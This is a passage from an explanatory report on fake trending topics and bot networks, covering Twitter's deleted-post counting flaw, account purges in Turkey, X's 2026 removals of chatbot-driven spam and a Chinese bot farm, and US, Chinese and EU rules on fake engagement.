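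These findings could all be correct, because the groups tracked different accounts and platforms. Some operators may have used Yandex's services while others did not. But the CAT-UA result is weak evidence that the strikes were responsible. If each topic were as likely to fall as to rise on any given day, at least three of the five would fall on both dates about 10% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, since topics in the same campaign tend to rise and fall together. Also, 11 October was a Sunday, when operators with a working week may post less anyway.

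A fall in pro-Kremlin messages could also come from genuine users and media organisations. The strikes disrupted payments, cloud services and internet connections in Russia, so some of them may have posted less. A better test would follow a fixed list of known false accounts for several weeks before and after the strikes, and compare them with ordinary Russian accounts on the same days of the week.

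The evidence so far is consistent with a brief, partial disruption of some networks, but does not support the claim that the strikes silenced Russian bots in general.

### What data researchers can get in 2026

Such claims have been harder to check quickly since Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Researchers can still do large studies of X, as the collection of Japanese-language posts shows, but outsiders no longer have a free, shared record like the EPFL team's 1% sample to check them against.

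The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two other routes to platform data. Article 40(12) covers data already public on very large platforms, and Article 40(4) allows access to internal data under stricter conditions. Internal data would be especially valuable for studying false trends, because it could show deleted posts, shared login details and the number of users who saw a topic without posting about it. Researchers could also use it to test whether a platform's measures against social bots work.

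Holnburger writes that, in practice, the procedures are often slow and platforms frequently refuse applications. The procedures are also designed for specific research projects. A team that wanted to study X during the Yandex strikes would have needed access beforehand, because an application made that week would have come too late to save posts that accounts deleted within minutes.

The law is little help with Weibo, because these duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Outsiders can still record the Hot Search List at regular intervals, as Cui and Kertész did every five minutes, and save whatever public posts and counters Weibo displays. These records are enough to study how long topics stay on the list, but not to calculate their hotness, which depends on searches and interaction rates that only Weibo can verify.

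Researchers can also revisit saved Weibo posts to see which have disappeared. But a missing post is harder to interpret than in the old Twitter data, where the notices recorded only deletions by users. On Weibo, the author may have deleted the post, or the company may have removed it as spam or censored it.

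## What platforms and governments do against false trends

Platforms can change how they calculate a trending list or remove the accounts behind a false trend, and governments can act against the businesses that sell the fake activity. Only a change to the calculation can stop a false trend before the public sees it. Removing accounts mostly makes the next attack more expensive. Court cases take even longer, and the developer of the Xingyuan app was sentenced 21 months after his arrest.

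### Changing how the list counts

Sellers of false trends in Turkey relied on Twitter to keep counting posts that their accounts had already deleted. A platform can fix this by subtracting deleted posts every time it refreshes the list of trends. In most attacks, this would have left only other people's posts to count.

Sellers would respond by leaving their posts up. If the platform kept checking, the false posts would have to stay online for as long as the keyword depended on them to trend. That would give spam filters, curious users and the owners of hijacked accounts time to detect them. The repair would not end the trade, but sellers could no longer protect their accounts by hiding the posts.

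The platform would also have to subtract deleted posts from a topic's usual level. Otherwise, someone could keep a rival's hashtag from trending by posting it thousands of times and then deleting the posts, which would raise the level that the next genuine burst has to exceed. Discounting deleted posts would have little effect on ordinary campaigns, since few supporters delete what they have just written, but it might hurt protesters under a repressive government more if fear made them delete their posts.

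If Twitter had required activity to stay high for half an hour before a topic could trend, it would have blocked many of the same attacks without checking for deletions. A single burst would have failed, and most other trends already took longer than that to appear. A seller could repeat the burst every five minutes, but would need about six times as many posts. The main drawback would be slower news of earthquakes and other emergencies.

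Neither repair would do much about the Indian campaigns, whose supporters left their posts up and drew others in. To reduce their effect, a platform would have to give less weight to accounts that act together. Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to resemble each other. They replace the number of people, *n*, with an effective number:

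$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between members of the group, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. Applied to posting histories, the formula would count 400 accounts as 400 if their histories were unrelated, but as about 10 if the histories had an average correlation of 0.1.

This would greatly affect a seller's accounts, because they join one attack after another on unrelated keywords. It would hardly affect the Indian volunteers, most of whom joined only one or two campaigns. A platform could counter the volunteers by discounting any sudden burst of posts, but that would also discount posts from football fans when their team scores.

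Giving less weight to accounts with a low reputation can push a real protest below a fake trend. If 1,000 people post about a protest, and 600 of them are new users whose posts count for a tenth of an established user's, the protest scores 460. A seller's topic posted by 500 aged or hijacked accounts scores 500 and ranks higher. X already discards accounts it does not consider credible, and a stricter filter would mainly hurt movements that bring new people to the platform.

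Human reviewers would easily recognise random dictionary words as spam, but only if they could see the deleted posts. They would also have to understand the language and politics of every country with its own list, and their employer would gain more control over which political slogans appear. Twitter tried a limited form of review around the 2020 US election, when it restricted the personalised American list to trends it had annotated with an explanation.

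The most drastic option is to remove the trending list. Twitter temporarily removed it in Ethiopia in November 2021, during the civil war, to reduce the risk that people would use trends to coordinate violence. Removing the list eliminates false trends, but bought reposts and views can still mislead readers. Genuine campaigns would also lose a way to reach people outside their own networks, though for most topics the loss would probably be small, judging by how few extra posts a listing brought in.

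### Twitter's response to the deletion flaw

The EPFL researchers reported the flaw to Twitter in 2019 and again in 2020. The company acknowledged it both times, according to EPFL. After the first report it declined to change anything, and after the second it stopped answering the researchers' emails.

Elmas found the attacks still under way on 7 April 2023, with thousands of accounts taking part. No later test of the flaw or announcement of a fix is known, so it is unclear whether X still counts deleted posts as of late 2026.

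### Seven purges in Turkey

While the flaw stayed open, Twitter removed accounts. Elmas identified seven purges, meaning months in which Twitter removed or locked at least 2,000 of the attacking accounts, although the paper's abstract mentions only six. The evidence for the main ones comes from when accounts began and stopped attacking:

| Accounts stopped | When those accounts had started attacking | What happened next |
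|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 85% before that month | A new group started the same month |
| July 2018 to February 2019 | Twitter removed 95% of the June 2018 group | New accounts started in January and February 2019 |
| February 2019 | 62% in January or February 2019 | Another group started in February and March |
| August 2019 | About 75% in the February and March group | No large new group until early 2021 |
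| October and November 2021 | 42% in those two months, 46% earlier in 2021 | New groups started in November 2021 and June 2022 |

Twitter had not published a record of the purges, so Elmas worked from the accounts' activity and from a check in February 2023 of which profiles still existed. In the later cases, including August 2019 and November 2021, most of the accounts stopped attacking but stayed online. Elmas suspects that Twitter had quietly restricted them, but their sellers could also have retired some of them.

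Sellers were prepared for purges because they, or their suppliers, kept spare accounts that could quickly replace the ones removed. Of the surviving accounts created in 2020, 84% did not join an attack until 2021 or later, and their first attacks peaked around February 2021, November 2021 and June 2022.

Twitter does not seem to have been more likely to remove accounts that took part in more attacks. About 40% of accounts had disappeared by February 2023, whether Elmas had detected them in one attack or in more than 20. Sellers therefore had little reason to leave an account idle after an attack.

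The purges still had some effect. More than 10,000 accounts stopped attacking in the large purge of autumn 2021, and the share of fake trends in Turkey's daily top five fell to 10% by March 2022, but it was back at 20% by November. The calm after August 2019 lasted longer, though lower demand during the pandemic may have contributed. Timing was also a weakness. Most of the accounts that stopped in June 2018 had started before that month's general election, so sellers could have used them during the campaign.

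### X's removals in 2026

X has removed accounts on a much larger scale in 2026. In April its head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company was suspending as many as 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). At that rate, X would suspend about 300,000 a day. This figure measures the company's effort, but not how many false accounts remain or how quickly their owners replace them.

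In July Bier announced that X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to write replies automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reproduces his posts about the campaign. He wrote that most of the accounts were publishing "thought-leadership slop" about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion from technology companies. He also said, without giving data, that 99.99% of spam on X is economically motivated.

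One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months. Some spammers had used Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to write replies until X blocked that method too. Bier said that X now responded to a new method within 12 to 18 hours, and that the same problem would have lasted for months at Twitter.

That would be an improvement against reply spam, which continues for days or weeks, but it is far too slow for a false trend. Even a 12-hour response takes about seven times as long as the typical attacked keyword stayed on Turkey's trending list. Fast removal also catches genuine users. One person told Bier that X had labelled his account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after he asked for a review. A suspension of that length could keep a real supporter out of an entire trend.

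### What X disclosed about a Chinese bot farm

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had blamed data centres in the United States for high electricity prices and strain on the grid. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) said it was unclear what X would do about the accounts, while TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that X had suspended those that broke its rules.

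X published some screenshots but did not name the accounts or release their posts. Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched a database of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in the screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X had therefore stopped at least some of the campaign months before it told the public.

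Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts. His evidence doesn't quite support that, because people can read a post without liking or answering it, and a search for one hashtag could have missed many of the 200 accounts. But X released no evidence of a larger audience. X's own announcement had 3.2 million views when Stan wrote about it.

OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) had described what looks like part of the same operation in June. The operators wrote their instructions to ChatGPT in Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. According to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, OpenAI linked them to a private Chinese company that worked for provincial government clients and found no sign that their posts had spread meaningfully beyond their own accounts.

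DiResta helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory, which analysed such operations until 2024. She compares X's announcement with Twitter's earlier practice. In October 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. The researchers found that 592,333 of the 705,864 posts, or 84%, had received no likes. Outsiders could not make that calculation from X's announcement, or find out what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing.

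Announcing a removal without data on the accounts' reach can also mislead the public, because it makes genuine critics easy to dismiss as bots. Some politicians claimed that 200,000 accounts were stirring up opposition to data centres, when the number was 200, within a larger network. An August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, cited by Axios, found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has a large financial interest in building them. DiResta still thinks X was right to remove the network, since false accounts can gain credibility if a platform leaves them alone.

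### American law on fake engagement

Since October 2024, the United States has banned the sale and purchase of "fake indicators of social media influence", which include followers, views, likes, reposts and comments that come from bots, invented people or hijacked accounts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, included the ban in a wider rule on fake reviews (16 C.F.R. § 465.8). Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation.

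The ban applies only if the seller or buyer knew, or should have known, that the activity was fake, and only if the activity misrepresents someone's influence or importance for a commercial purpose. It clearly covers a café that buys reposts to look popular, but probably not a political party that buys them to promote a slogan.

The rule covers sellers more broadly than buyers. A buyer breaks it only by misrepresenting its own influence for a commercial purpose, but a seller breaks it by supplying activity that customers can use that way. A web shop that sells reposts to anyone could therefore be liable even if a particular customer's purpose is political.

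It is less clear whether the rule covers a place on a trending list. The rule defines an indicator as a metric that the public uses to judge the influence of a person or organisation, and a hashtag is not a person or organisation. The FTC could still act against the false reposts that made the hashtag trend, if they met the rule's other conditions.

In 2019, before the rule existed, the FTC settled with the owner of Devumi, a company that had sold fake followers, views and likes. The settlement banned him from selling them and set a judgment of $2.5 million, but the FTC suspended most of it once he had paid $250,000. The new rule makes penalties easier to obtain, but not easier to collect from a shop in Turkey or Russia that takes cryptocurrency.

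### Chinese prosecutions and controls on rankings

China can prosecute sellers under its criminal law. In 2013 the country's highest court and prosecution office declared that charging to delete posts, or to publish information the seller knows to be false, could count as illegal business operations. For an individual, the threshold is 50,000 yuan in turnover or 20,000 yuan in gains.

This fits a water army that spreads invented accusations against a client's competitor. It fits repost sellers less well, because a repost of a pop star's video contains no false information, even if the total number of reposts is misleading. The charge against Xingyuan's developer concerned the tool he sold, so the court did not have to decide whether the reposts were false.

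In August 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, also told platforms to abolish popularity rankings of individual celebrities, like the one Jay Chou's fans had tried to climb. This removed one reason for buying or producing false activity, but it also ended a harmless competition for fans who followed the rules. That December the agency began a campaign against inflated traffic figures and water armies.

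Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. Article 14 forbids platforms to use algorithms to create false likes, comments or reposts, or to manipulate rankings or control hot searches to influence public opinion or avoid supervision. It therefore covers interference by the platform itself, such as the anchored ranks that Cui and Kertész suspected on Weibo. But the government that enforces the article also censors Weibo. In June 2020 the regulator's Beijing office made Weibo suspend its Hot Search List for a week, after accusing the company of interfering with the spread of information online. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such an order reduces manipulation of the list or increases government control over it.

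### The European Union and X

The EU's Digital Services Act places duties on platforms rather than on the people who sell false engagement. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create for elections and public debate, including those from inauthentic use and automated manipulation. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The law does not require a specific fix, such as subtracting deleted posts, but a platform that ignored a known flaw would have to explain why its other measures were adequate. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

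The European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the Commission found X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams. The Commission also found that X kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data.

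Of the issues in the decision, only the checkmark has much to do with false accounts. It used to show that Twitter had confirmed who owned an account, but X now sells it to subscribers, so a sockpuppet's operator can buy a sign of credibility. The decision did not determine whether X does enough to stop coordinated accounts or false trends.

X has since agreed to some changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes X's plan to improve its advertising record and give eligible researchers free, faster access to public data. X must also stop using its terms of service to forbid those researchers from collecting public posts automatically. The Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission accepted the plan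 on 16 July 2026 after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out.

X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. The US Justice Department announced on 24 September 2026 that it had applied to support X's case, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

An older investigation, which the Commission opened in December 2023, is more relevant to false trends because it partly concerns how X deals with the manipulation of information. That part was still open when the Commission issued the fine. In January 2026 the Commission extended the investigation to how X manages the risks of its recommender systems (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The law defines a recommender system broadly enough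 to include a trending list, so the investigation could lead the Commission to demand changes to how X ranks topics.
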